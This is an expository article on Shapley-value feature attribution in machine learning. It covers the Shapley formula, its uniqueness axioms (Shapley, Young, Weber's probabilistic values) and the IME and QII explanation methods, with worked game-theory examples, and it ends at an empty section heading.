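# Shapley-value feature attribution: the methods that share the formula and the axioms behind it

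## Background: features as players and the Shapley formula

Shapley-value feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining the output of machine-learning models. A model takes inputs, called features, and returns a prediction. A medical model's features might include age, blood pressure and a test result. A feature attribution gives each feature a number that measures how much it contributed to a chosen quantity, most often a single prediction. The methods include IME, QII, SHAP and SAGE, and they all compute these numbers with a formula called the Shapley value. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*, as a way to value the prospect of taking part in a game. The methods apply the formula to different games, which can change the numbers a great deal.

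Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, explain a model's prediction for one passenger on the Titanic. With no features known, the model put a passenger's chance of survival at 32%. For this passenger it predicted 67%. Being female was the only feature that raised the figure. Travelling third class lowered it, and being an adult lowered it slightly. This is a local attribution, because it explains one prediction. A global attribution scores the features on the model's behaviour over a whole data set. Both kinds describe the model, not the real events behind the data. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn against reading attributions as causal effects, which requires assumptions about how the data arose that few studies state.

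### Why one feature at a time is not enough

The Titanic numbers were easy to get because the model was a Naive Bayes classifier. It treats the features as independent once the outcome is known, so after taking logarithms, each feature adds its own term to the total. Most models can't be split into one term per feature. The obvious thing to try is to hide or change one feature at a time and measure how far the prediction moves, restoring each feature before going on to the next.

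Štrumbelj and Kononenko knew of two earlier methods that could explain any classifier, and both worked roughly by hiding one input at a time and checking how the output changed. Their counterexample is "1 OR 1", which equals 1. With the first input hidden, someone who knows logic can still tell that the answer is 1, so the first input appears not to matter. The same is true of the second. Both inputs therefore get a score of zero, which leaves the answer unexplained.

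Replacing OR with AND produces the opposite error. Changing either input to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, so each input gets credit for the whole result and the credits add up to twice the amount to be explained. Both errors occur because a feature's effect depends on which others are present, and changing one feature at a time from the full set measures that effect only when all the others are present. Štrumbelj and Kononenko addressed this by considering every subset of the features.

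### The game and the formula

Shapley-value feature attribution takes its terms from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how groups might share what they earn together. A game is a function v that gives a number v(S) to every subset S of a set of players, and each subset is called a coalition. The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S is the change in value when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

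The textbook chapter *Cooperative Games* gives an example in which a fighter, a wizard and a bard have beaten a dragon and must divide 1,000 gold coins. They know from past encounters that each of them alone would have won nothing, the fighter and the wizard together 900, the fighter and the bard 400, and the wizard and the bard 600. So the fighter's marginal contribution is 0 to the empty coalition, 900 to the wizard alone, and 400 to the wizard and bard together.

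Which of these figures should count? Shapley's answer was to average them, over all the orders in which the players could join. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the result as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. For n players, write P for the set of players who come before i in a given order. The Shapley value of i is then

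$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[\,v(P \cup \{i\}) - v(P)\,\big].$$

Three players can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Fighter | Wizard | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter, wizard, bard | 0 | 900 | 100 |
| Fighter, bard, wizard | 0 | 600 | 400 |
| Wizard, fighter, bard | 900 | 0 | 100 |
| Wizard, bard, fighter | 400 | 0 | 600 |
| Bard, fighter, wizard | 400 | 600 | 0 |
| Bard, wizard, fighter | 400 | 600 | 0 |
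| **Average** | **350** | **450** | **200** |

Every order starts with nobody and ends with the full party, so each row adds up to 1,000 coins, and so do the averages. By contrast, the one-at-a-time approach takes each player out of the full party in turn and gives losses of 400, 600 and 100. These add up to 1,100 coins, which is more than the party has.

Most papers on feature attribution print the formula in another form, as a weighted sum over the coalitions S that do not contain i:

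$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[\,v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\,\big].$$

Here |S| is the number of players in S. This form agrees with the average over orders because it groups the orders by which players come before i. For a given coalition S, its members can arrive before i in |S|! orders, and the remaining n − |S| − 1 players can arrive after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. Player i makes the same marginal contribution in all of these orders, so the sum over orders contains that contribution |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! times. Dividing by n! gives the weight, which is therefore the probability that exactly the players in S precede i in a random order, as MathWorld's *Shapley Value* notes.

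For the fighter, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for the wizard alone, 1/6 for the bard alone, and 1/3 for the two together. The weighted sum is 0 + 150 + 66.7 + 133.3 = 350 again. A player is equally likely to come first, second or third, so each coalition size has a total weight of 1/3. There are two coalitions of size one, so each has a weight of 1/6.

One of the games in Shapley's 1967 paper is close to the "1 OR 1" problem. Two traders own a right glove each, a third owns a left glove, and a pair sells for a dollar. Either right glove is redundant, since there is still a pair to sell without it, so the one-at-a-time approach would value both right gloves at nothing. The Shapley value gives redundant players a small share, here a sixth of a dollar for each owner of a right glove, and leaves two thirds for the owner of the left glove. Each right-glove owner adds value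 in only one of the six orders in which the traders can arrive, when they come after the left-glove owner and before the other right-glove owner.

The exact Shapley formula uses the value of every coalition. A game with n players has 2ⁿ coalitions, which is 8 for three players and over a million for twenty. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about twenty features.

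Other averages are possible, such as one that weights all coalitions equally or one that favours some orders over others. The usual defence of Shapley's choice is the theorem in his 1953 paper that no other rule satisfies a short list of conditions, or axioms.

### From a model to a game

Shapley's 1953 paper takes the function v as given and explicitly assumes that it describes the game adequately. In the 1967 paper, v(S) is the amount that a coalition S can be sure of winning whatever the other players do. For gloves or cornfields, one can work out this amount from the facts of the case.

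In game-theoretic terms, *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) describes features as the players, sets of features as the coalitions, and the predictive content of each set as its payoff. Sometimes this translation to machine learning is direct. In an exercise in *Cooperative Games*, the players are three features of a linear regression, and v(S) is the share of the variation in the target that a regression on the features in S explains. The first feature explains 0.122 alone. It contributes 0.077 when added to the second, 0.030 when added to the third, and 0.003 when added to both. Building this game takes seven small regressions, one for each non-empty set of features.

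But the seven regressions are seven different models, and the person asking for an explanation usually wants to know about one, such as the model that turned down a loan. That model expects all its inputs. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Explaining by Removing* that, for most models, removing a feature is therefore more complicated than not supplying it. A function of three variables has no value when given only two. The trained model alone determines v only for the full set of features, so whoever applies the Shapley formula must first define v for the other coalitions.

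Filling them in takes two decisions. The first is the removal rule, which determines what the model outputs when only the features in S are known. The rule can put fixed reference values in the empty places, or average the output over values drawn from the data, and there is more than one way to draw them. The second decision is which quantity to divide. Dividing the prediction for one case, or the model's error on that case, gives local attributions. Dividing the model's error over a whole data set gives global attributions. Any removal rule can be combined with any quantity.

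Shapley values can depend heavily on the removal rule. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies its two inputs, so its output at (1, 1) is 1. If an absent input is set to 0, v is 0 for every coalition except the full one, and each feature gets half the credit. If the reference values are instead 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, the second feature alone brings the output to 1 and the first never adds anything, so the second gets all the credit. Both calculations are correct and explain the same prediction of the same model, but they use different reference values.

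The Shapley formula cannot correct for a badly defined game. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) argue that the choice of v should be kept separate from the rule for dividing it, and note that the axioms constrain only the division. They regard the choice of v as the most significant decision in feature attribution, and Sarpong and Commey say much the same. Some recent papers state explicitly that they made a choice. For example, *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) defines its game with one removal rule and names two others that it could have used.

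Game theorists normally set the value of the empty coalition, v(∅), to zero. A model still has some typical output when no inputs are known, such as the 32% for the Titanic, so papers on attribution either subtract this starting figure from every v(S) or keep it as a separate term. Both approaches give the same marginal contributions and therefore the same scores.

### A two-feature example

Two features and two very simple models are enough to bring out most of the differences between the methods. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the population divides as follows:

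| | x2 = 1 | x2 = 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x1 = 1** | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| **x1 = 0** | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| **Total** | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The two features are positively correlated. Of the cases with x1 = 1, 80% also have x2 = 1, compared with 30% of the cases with x1 = 0. If the features were independent, both percentages would be 60%.

Model A returns "x1 OR x2", which is 1 if at least one of the features is 1 and 0 otherwise. Model B returns x1 and does not use x2. The case to explain is (1, 1), for which both models return 1. The average output over the population is 0.72 for model A and 0.60 for model B. If the starting point is the average output, the amount to divide between the features is 0.28 for model A and 0.40 for model B.

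Model A is the "1 OR 1" problem with a population added. If x1 is known to be 1, the output is 1 regardless of x2, and the same holds with the features swapped, so v is 1 for either feature alone and for both together. Only the value of the empty coalition is open to dispute.

For model B, v is 1 for x1 alone and for both features, again whichever removal rule is used. For the coalition that contains only x2, the value depends on the rule. Some rules give the average output of 0.60, because model B does not use x2. Others give 0.80, because a person who knew only that x2 = 1 would put the chance that x1 = 1 at 80%, and so would expect model B to return 0.80.

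## 1953 to 1988: the axioms and the proof that one rule satisfies them

Once every coalition has a value, a rule turns those values into scores. A rule is any function φ that takes a game v on a fixed set N of n players and returns a number φᵢ(v) for each player i. Many rules are possible. As an illustration, *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) gives each player the average value of the coalitions it belongs to. In the paper's three-player game, the full coalition earns 8, but this rule returns 4.25, 5 and 6, which sum to 15.25, so it doesn't divide the 8 among the players. An axiom is a requirement that a rule must meet in every game, such as that the scores sum to the value of the full coalition. Shapley proved in 1953 that a few such axioms together determine exactly one rule.

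### The four axioms

Recent papers, such as *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), usually list four axioms, for games in which v(∅) = 0:

- Efficiency: the scores φᵢ(v) of all the players add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
- Null player: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
- Additivity: for any two games v and w, φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w), where v + w is the game in which each coalition earns v(S) + w(S).

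Under efficiency, the players' shares add up to exactly what they earned together. Under symmetry, two players who always add the same amount get the same share. A null player, who never changes what a group earns, gets nothing.

Additivity relates the scores in one game to the scores in another. Suppose the party of adventurers fights two dragons. They can divide each hoard separately, or pool the two and divide once, and additivity requires that each adventurer receives the same total either way. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, gives a version with averages. If the players will play one of two games, each with probability one half, the value of their prospects is the average of the values of the two games. This version suits Shapley's original aim of valuing a player's prospects.

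Shapley's own list had three axioms, because he combined efficiency and null player into one. He called a coalition T a carrier if the players outside it make no difference, so that v(S) = v(S ∩ T) for every S. His axiom required the scores of the members of any carrier T to add up to v(T). The full set N is always a carrier, which gives efficiency. If player i is null, N without i is also a carrier and has the same value as N. The scores therefore add up to the same total whether or not i's is included, so i's score is zero.

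### The proof

The proof breaks a game into simpler games for which the axioms allow only one set of scores. For every non-empty coalition T there is a unanimity game, in which a coalition earns 1 if it contains all of T and 0 otherwise. Multiplying this game by a number c makes every coalition that contains T earn c. Players outside T never change what a coalition earns, so they get zero by the null player axiom. The members of T are interchangeable, because a coalition missing any one of them earns 0, so they get equal scores by symmetry. The scores add up to c by efficiency, so each member of T gets c/|T|. This holds for negative c as well.

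It remains to write an arbitrary game as a sum of these pieces. The right multiple for T is its dividend d(T), the part of v(T) that no smaller coalition accounts for:

$$d(T) = v(T) - \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subsetneq T} d(R).$$

One computes the dividends from the bottom up, starting with single players, then pairs, and so on. There is also a direct formula, which adds and subtracts the values of the coalitions inside T with alternating signs:

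$$d(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, v(R).$$

By construction, v(S) is the sum of the dividends of all the coalitions inside S. The unanimity game of T, written $u_T$ in the formula below, pays out to exactly those coalitions that contain T. So

$$v = \sum_{T \neq \emptyset} d(T)\, u_T .$$

Additivity now gives the scores for v as the sum of the scores for the pieces:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{d(T)}{|T|}.$$

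In other words, the members of each coalition split its dividend equally. No rule that satisfies the four axioms can return anything else.

In the dragon game, each adventurer alone wins nothing, so each one's dividend is zero. Each pair's dividend is therefore what the pair wins: 900 for the fighter and wizard, 400 for the fighter and bard, and 600 for the wizard and bard. These add up to 1,900, but the full party wins only 1,000, so the dividend of all three is −900. The fighter's score is 900/2 + 400/2 − 900/3 = 350, which is also the fighter's average contribution over the six joining orders.

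A negative dividend means that the players' contributions overlap. Model A from the two-feature example, which returns "x1 OR x2", has one. Relative to the average output of 0.72, each feature alone is worth 0.28, and the two together are also worth 0.28. Each feature's own dividend is therefore 0.28, and the joint dividend is −0.28. The features split the joint dividend equally, so each scores 0.28 − 0.14 = 0.14. The model "x1 AND x2" needs both features. If an absent feature counts as 0, the single dividends are zero and the joint dividend is the whole amount.

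So far the argument shows that at most one rule satisfies the axioms. There might be none, if the axioms contradicted each other. To rule this out, one checks the Shapley formula in its first form, as an average over orders:

- Efficiency holds because in every order the marginal contributions take the total from v(∅) to v(N), as the rows of the dragon table did.
- Null player holds because the average of zeros is zero.
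- Additivity holds because a player's marginal contribution in v + w is the sum of its marginal contributions in v and in w.
- Symmetry takes a little more work. Pair each order with the order in which i and j have swapped places. If i comes before j in the original, then j joins the same players in the swapped order, and adds the same amount. If j comes first, then i joins some coalition Q ∪ {j} in the original and j joins Q ∪ {i} in the swapped order. Both coalitions have the same value and both become Q ∪ {i, j}, so the contributions are again equal.

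Many papers strengthen additivity to linearity, which also requires that multiplying a game by a constant multiplies the scores by the same constant. The proof does not need this, because the other three axioms already fix the scores for every multiple of a unanimity game.

Shapley's original theorem concerned superadditive games, in which two separate coalitions never lose by joining. A unanimity game multiplied by −900 is not superadditive, so the proof must first move the negative pieces to the other side of the equation, which makes both sides superadditive, and then apply additivity. *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (Dubey, 1975) gave a simple proof for the class of all games. Feature attribution needs this wider class because a feature can lower a prediction and two features can duplicate each other.

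### What each axiom excludes

If one of the axioms followed from the other three, it would be idle. None does, because for each axiom there is a rule that breaks it and satisfies the rest. To see all four rules at work, add a squire to the party who contributes nothing to any coalition:

| Rule | Fighter | Wizard | Bard | Squire | Total | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 350 | 450 | 200 | 0 | 1,000 | none |
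| Banzhaf value | 425 | 525 | 275 | 0 | 1,225 | efficiency |
| Fixed order (as listed) | 0 | 900 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | symmetry |
| Equal split among everyone | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 1,000 | null player |
| Equal split among non-null players | 333.3 | 333.3 | 333.3 | 0 | 1,000 | additivity |

The Banzhaf value takes its name from the lawyer John Banzhaf, who used it in the 1960s to measure voting power. It averages a player's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the other players, with the same weight for each coalition:

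$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \not\ni i} \big[\,v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\,\big].$$

The players' Banzhaf values can add up to more than the group earns, as in the table, or to less. If three players earn 1 only when all of them are present, each player can join four coalitions of the others, counting the empty one, and adds 1 only when joining the other two together. The Banzhaf value averages over the four coalitions, so each player gets 1/4 and 1/4 is left unassigned. The Shapley value gives each player 1/3.

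Rescaling the Banzhaf scores makes them add up, but the scaling factor varies from game to game, so additivity fails. Weber (1979), in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, found a stranger consequence in voting. Three large voters hold 40, 30 and 20 votes out of 100, a motion needs 55, and the last 10 votes are split among many tiny voters. As the tiny voters grow more numerous, the rescaled Banzhaf shares of the three large voters shrink towards zero. If the largest voter gives a very small part of its votes to the tiny ones, its share rises to a third. This is because about half the tiny voters, with 5 votes between them, can be expected to join any coalition, and 30 + 20 + 5 happens to equal exactly 55, so a tiny voter is unusually likely to tip the result.

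The fixed-order rule picks one order of joining and gives each player their marginal contribution in that order. In a two-player game with v(1) = v(2) = 1 and v(1,2) = 3, if player 2 joins first, player 2 gets 1 and player 1 gets 2, although nothing in the game distinguishes them. The Shapley value gives each player 1.5. The weighted Shapley value, which *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) uses as its example of a rule without symmetry, breaks symmetry more mildly. It divides each dividend in proportion to fixed weights for the players. With weights of 3 to 1, the joint dividend of 1 in this game splits into 0.75 and 0.25, so the players get 1.75 and 1.25.

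Splitting the total equally among all players satisfies efficiency, symmetry and additivity, but it gives the squire as much as the wizard. Any weighted average of this rule and the Shapley value also satisfies those three axioms, so the null player axiom is needed to exclude a whole family of rules. Model B ignores one of its two features, yet an equal split would give that feature half the credit.

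Excluding null players from the equal split fixes that problem but violates additivity. Suppose that in one game player 1 earns 1 on its own and player 2 is null, so the scores are 1 and 0. In another game the two players earn 1 together and nothing alone, so the scores are 0.5 each. Adding the scores gives 1.5 and 0.5. In the sum of the two games, neither player is null and the total is 2, so the rule gives each player 1. The rule looks fair at first sight, and additivity is the only one of the four axioms that rules it out.

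### Young's theorem

Additivity is the least intuitive of the four axioms. It isn't obvious why a fair division of one hoard should have anything to do with the division of another. The game theorist H. P. Young found a way to do without it, in a theorem published in 1985. An earlier version is Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*. It keeps efficiency and symmetry, and replaces both null player and additivity with strong monotonicity: if

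$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \;\ge\; w(S \cup \{i\}) - w(S)$$

for every coalition S without i, then φᵢ(v) ≥ φᵢ(w). A player who contributes at least as much to every coalition as before can't get a lower score. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies the three conditions. (The 2017 paper that introduced SHAP restated this theorem for models and called symmetry redundant, which van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, refutes with a counterexample.)

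Strong monotonicity implies that a player's score depends only on that player's own marginal contributions. If these are the same in games v and w, the condition applies in both directions, so the two scores must be equal. Together with symmetry and efficiency, this implies the null player axiom. Symmetry and efficiency give every player zero in the game where every coalition earns zero, and a null player in any other game has the same marginal contributions as in that one, so its score is also zero.

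Pintér (2015), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, gives a proof that gets from a lopsided game to a completely symmetric one by a chain of small changes. Applied to the dragon game, with the wizard's score as the target, it goes through two invented games:

| | Dragon game | Second game | Third game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fighter and wizard | 900 | 900 | 600 |
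| Fighter and bard | 400 | 600 | 600 |
| Wizard and bard | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| All three | 1,000 | 1,200 | 900 |

In the third game all three players are interchangeable, so each gets 300. The bard's marginal contributions are the same in the second game as in the third: 0 alone, 600 when joining either of the others, and 300 when joining both. So the bard also gets 300 in the second game. That leaves 900 for the fighter and the wizard, who are interchangeable in that game and get 450 each. The wizard's marginal contributions are the same in the dragon game as in the second game: 0 alone, 900 when joining the fighter, 600 when joining the bard, and 600 when joining both. The wizard must therefore get 450 in the dragon game, which is the Shapley value, derived here without adding two games together. Similar steps give the scores of the fighter and the bard.

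Young's own proof for the class of all games is an induction on the number of coalitions whose dividend is not zero. If there are none, every coalition earns zero and every player scores zero. Suppose the result holds for games with up to k such coalitions, and take a game with k + 1. If a player is missing from at least one of these coalitions, it is null in that coalition's piece of the game, so deleting the piece changes neither its marginal contributions nor its score. The smaller game has only k pieces, so the score is the Shapley value. Any remaining players belong to all k + 1 coalitions, which makes them interchangeable. By efficiency and symmetry, they share equally whatever the others left. The Shapley value does the same, so the two rules agree for every player.

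Some people find Young's version more persuasive than Shapley's, partly because strong monotonicity is a principle they already hold about pay. Hart notes that economists have long favoured paying people according to their marginal contributions. The theorem also assumes little. Young points out that the proof uses strong monotonicity only to show that a player with the same marginal contributions in two games gets the same score in both, a condition he thought barely stronger than the null player axiom by itself. Shapley's axioms already imply this condition, since a player with the same marginal contributions in v and w is null in the game v − w. Surprisingly, additivity then follows without being assumed.

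The condition still forbids a player's score from rising just because the others have done better, so someone who thinks colleagues should share in each other's good fortune will not accept it. The equal split among everyone fails the condition for this reason, but it satisfies Nimrod Megiddo's weaker condition that nobody should lose when the value of the full coalition rises and all other values stay the same.

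### Weber's probabilistic values

In his chapter *Probabilistic values for games* (1988), Robert Weber asked which rules remain possible when some of the axioms are dropped. He argued that efficiency is natural when a group wants to divide what it has earned, but less so when each player is judging its own prospects, since the players may have different information and their judgements need not add up to any particular total.

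To see what the other requirements leave, start with a rule that is linear. The score of player i is then a weighted sum of the values of the coalitions. Take a non-empty coalition T without i, and consider the game in which only T and T ∪ {i} earn 1. Player i is null in this game, so its score is zero, and the weights on the two coalitions must cancel. The values therefore enter the score only in pairs, as marginal contributions:

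$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{T \not\ni i} p_i(T)\,\big[\,v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\,\big].$$

Two further requirements turn the weights into probabilities. The first is that a player who adds the same amount to every coalition scores that amount, which makes the weights add up to 1. The second is that no player gets a negative score in a game where extra players never do harm, which rules out negative weights. For example, take a coalition T that excludes player i, and a game where a coalition earns 1 if it contains T and at least one other player, and 0 otherwise. Extra players never do harm in this game, and i's only non-zero marginal contribution is 1, to T itself. Player i's score is therefore p_i(T), so p_i(T) can't be negative.

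Weber calls such a rule a probabilistic value. In his interpretation, a coalition forms gradually and at some point invites player i to join. Player i assigns probability p_i(T) to T being the coalition that invites it, and the score is the amount i expects to add. The one-at-a-time approach to features is also a probabilistic value, with all the probability on the coalition of all the other features. Gevaert and Saeys classify occlusion, an image method that blanks out one part of the input at a time, as a removal-based method of the same general kind, with weights other than Shapley's.

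Adding symmetry back, without efficiency, leaves weights that depend only on the size of the coalition. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, studied these rules, which they called semivalues, for games of any finite size. Weber describes them using random arrival times. Every other player arrives at a time drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, while i's arrival time follows a distribution of its own. Player i's score is the average amount it adds to the players who have already arrived. This gives the Shapley value if i's arrival time is also uniform, and the Banzhaf value if i always arrives at 1/2, because each other player then has an even chance of arriving before i.

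This explains why the Banzhaf values sum to 3/4 instead of 1 when three players earn 1 only together. The last player to arrive adds the whole 1, and under the Banzhaf value each player believes it has a 1/4 chance of being last. These beliefs can't all be right, because one of the three must be last and so the chances must sum to 1. Weber proved that the Shapley value is the only semivalue whose scores always sum to what all the players earn together, and so the only one in which the players' expectations are consistent with each other.

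Restoring efficiency but not symmetry leaves the random-order values. These use the same probability distribution over joining orders for every player, and each player's score is its expected marginal contribution. The fixed-order rule is the extreme case, with all the probability on a single order. *Shapley-like values without symmetry* (2018) credits the random-order result to Weber and reaches a similar one by a different method.

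Hart had suggested studying Young's theorem without symmetry, and Khmelnitskaya (1999) did so in *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games*. For three or more players, the random-order values are the only efficient rules that satisfy the null player axiom, depend only on marginal contributions, and never lower a player's score when coalitions containing that player become more valuable. Linearity again follows without being assumed, but this fails with two players. For example, a rule could give player 1 the smaller of its two possible marginal contributions and player 2 the larger of its own. The scores would still add up to the total in every game, but the rule would not be linear.

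### What "only" means in the theorem

Shapley's theorem covers rules that assign scores in every game with a given set of players. On a narrower class of games, other rules can also satisfy his axioms, because an axiom may apply to few of those games or none. Pintér notes that this happens on strictly monotone games, in which every player adds something to every coalition. These games have no null players, so the null player axiom excludes nothing, and an equal split among all players satisfies all four axioms. Young's axioms still single out the Shapley value there, which is another point in their favour. Dubey found that Shapley's axioms also fail to single out one rule on two classes of voting games, where every coalition either wins or loses. He changed one of the axioms, and the Shapley value was again the only rule that satisfied them all.

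Someone explaining a single prediction has one game, and might wonder why it should matter how a rule behaves in all the others. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that it's enough to impose the axioms on the games one can build by adding and subtracting the subgames of v, in which only some of the players count. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell went further in 1989 and did without any comparison of rules across unrelated games. They gave each coalition S a single number P(S), which they called its potential, with P(∅) = 0. A player's score in S is the amount by which the potential drops when that player leaves, and the only requirement is that these scores add up:

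$$\sum_{i \in S} \big[\,P(S) - P(S \setminus \{i\})\,\big] = v(S).$$

This equation determines every potential, starting from the smallest coalitions. In the dragon game the potentials are 0 for each adventurer alone, 450 for the fighter and wizard, 200 for the fighter and bard, and 300 for the wizard and bard. For the full party, three times the potential, minus the pairs' total of 950, must equal 1,000, so the potential is 650. The fighter's score is 650 − 300 = 350, the wizard's is 650 − 200 = 450, and the bard's is 650 − 450 = 200.

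These theorems don't determine which game to use. For model B, the removal rule determines whether x2 alone is worth 0.60 or 0.80. If it is worth 0.60, x2 is a null player and must score zero, but if it is worth 0.80, the same axioms give it a positive score. Each score is the only one possible for its own game. Gevaert and Saeys observe that attribution methods that satisfy the same axioms, and are supposedly unique for that reason, often contradict each other in practice.

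## 2009 to 2016: IME and QII explain single decisions

IME and QII, two methods older than SHAP, define the game for a single prediction in different ways, so they can score the same prediction differently. IME, the Interactions Method for Explanation, came from the University of Ljubljana in 2009. QII, Quantitative Input Influence, came from Carnegie Mellon University in 2016. Its designers wanted to let people find out why an algorithm had turned them down and let regulators check the algorithm for discrimination.

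### IME: from retraining to averaging

In *Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values*, Strumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Sikonja (2009) removed features from a model in the most literal way, by retraining it without them. They trained a classifier on every subset of the features. The value of a coalition S was the prediction, for the case in question, of the classifier trained only on the features in S, minus the prediction of a classifier trained on no features.

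Retraining a classifier for each subset of features avoids the need for invented inputs, but ten features require 1,024 classifiers. Štrumbelj and Kononenko also pointed out that retraining makes the method depend on the learning algorithm and require the original training data, which someone explaining a finished model may not have.

It is also unclear which model the scores describe. Model B from the two-feature example returns x1 and ignores x2. If x1 is also the label it was meant to learn, a good classifier trained on x2 alone would output 0.80 when x2 = 1, because 80% of those cases have the label 1. The starting point is 0.60, so x2 alone is worth 0.20. The Shapley value then gives 0.30 to x1 and 0.10 to x2. Since model B does not use x2, the 0.10 comes from the classifier trained on x2 alone.

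In 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko kept the original classifier and averaged over the absent features instead. Write A for the set of all possible inputs, x for the case to explain, and $(x_S, y_{\bar S})$ for an input that takes the features in S from x and the others from y. Then

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{y \in A}\big[\,f(x_S, y_{\bar S}) - f(y)\,\big].$$

This is the average prediction when the features in S have their actual values, minus the average when no feature values are known. Štrumbelj and Kononenko gave every combination of values for the features outside S the same weight because they did not want to assume in advance that some feature values were more relevant than others. These weights do not reflect how common each combination is. In the two-feature population, 48% of cases are (1, 1) and 12% are (1, 0), but IME gives each a weight of one quarter when neither value is known.

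For "1 OR 1", three of the four possible inputs give 1, so the average output is 3/4. Once either feature is known to be 1, the output is certain to be 1, so each feature alone is worth 1/4, and so are the two together. Their joint dividend is therefore 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/4. Each feature's score is its own 1/4 plus half of the joint dividend, which is 1/8. The two scores add up to the 1/4 difference between the output and the average, whereas changing one input at a time gave both features zero. Model A is the same function, so IME gives each feature a score of 0.125 whatever the population looks like.

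EXPLAIN is one of the older methods that IME improved on. Robnik-Šikonja (2018), in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, applies it to a perfect model of a parity rule, in which the class depends on whether an odd number of three binary features equal 1. A fourth feature is irrelevant. Removing any one of the three relevant features lowers the model's confidence from 1 to 0.5, which is chance, so EXPLAIN gives each of them 0.5. These values add up to 1.5, although knowing all the features raises the confidence by only 0.5. Under IME, a coalition has zero value unless it contains all three relevant features, so they split the 0.5 equally and get 1/6 each. Both methods give the irrelevant feature zero.

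### Why equal shares give the Shapley value

Štrumbelj and Kononenko split the prediction into interactions rather than starting from the axioms. These interactions are the dividends from the proof of Shapley's theorem. Since an interaction would not exist without each of its members, they treated the members as equally responsible and gave each an equal share.

They then proved that these scores are the Shapley values by counting how often each coalition's value occurs in the sum. Take a coalition S without i, and let k = n − |S| − 1 be the number of features that are neither in S nor equal to i. The value v(S ∪ {i}) enters the interaction of every set W that contains S ∪ {i}. Among these, $\binom{k}{a}$ sets have exactly a further features. In each of them, v(S ∪ {i}) has the sign $(-1)^a$, and the equal split divides it by |S| + 1 + a. Its total weight in the score of feature i is therefore

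$$\sum_{a=0}^{k} \frac{(-1)^a \binom{k}{a}}{|S|+1+a} = \int_0^1 t^{|S|}(1-t)^k\,dt = \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}.$$

The first equality follows from expanding (1 − t)ᵏ and integrating term by term, and the second is a standard integral, the beta function. The value v(S) enters the same interactions with the opposite sign, because W has one more member outside S than outside S ∪ {i}. The two values therefore combine into the marginal contribution v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), with the same weight as in the Shapley formula.

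The integral also matches Weber's model of random arrival times. If feature i arrives at time t, then $t^{|S|}(1-t)^k$ is the probability that exactly the features in S have arrived before it.

This derivation replaces the list of axioms with one assumption, that the features in an interaction share it equally. Equal sharing is natural when nothing else is known about the features, but it isn't required. The weighted Shapley value splits the same interactions unequally, and its scores still add up to the same total.

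### The sampling algorithm

The number of ways to fill in the absent features grows exponentially, just as the number of coalitions does. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's algorithm samples both at once. To estimate the score of feature i for the case x, it repeats these steps m times:

1. Draw a random order of the features and a random input y.
2. Build an input that takes feature i, and every feature before it in the order, from x, and the rest from y.
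3. Build a second input that is the same except that feature i also comes from y.
4. Run the model on both inputs and subtract the second prediction from the first.

The estimate is the average of the m differences. It is unbiased because each difference has an expected value of φᵢ. For the first feature of "1 OR 1", the difference is 1 if that feature comes first in the order and y is (0, 0), and 0 otherwise. The first case has probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, so the expected difference is 1/8, which is the correct score.

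The number of repetitions needed for a given accuracy follows from the central limit theorem:

$$m = \frac{z^2 \sigma_i^2}{e^2}.$$

Here e is the largest error allowed, σᵢ² is the variance of the differences, and z depends on the confidence level (about 2.58 for 99%). Since predictions lie between 0 and 1, each difference lies between −1 and 1, so its variance is at most 1. Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate that keeping the error below 0.01 with 99% confidence takes about 65,000 samples per feature in the worst case. This number doesn't depend on the number of features, but the procedure has to run once for each feature. Because e is squared, halving the error takes four times as many samples.

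Actual variances are lower. The largest Štrumbelj and Kononenko measured for any feature was 0.44, which reduces the requirement to about 29,000 samples. For the first feature of "1 OR 1", the variance is 0.11, and about 7,000 samples are enough.

### How IME performed

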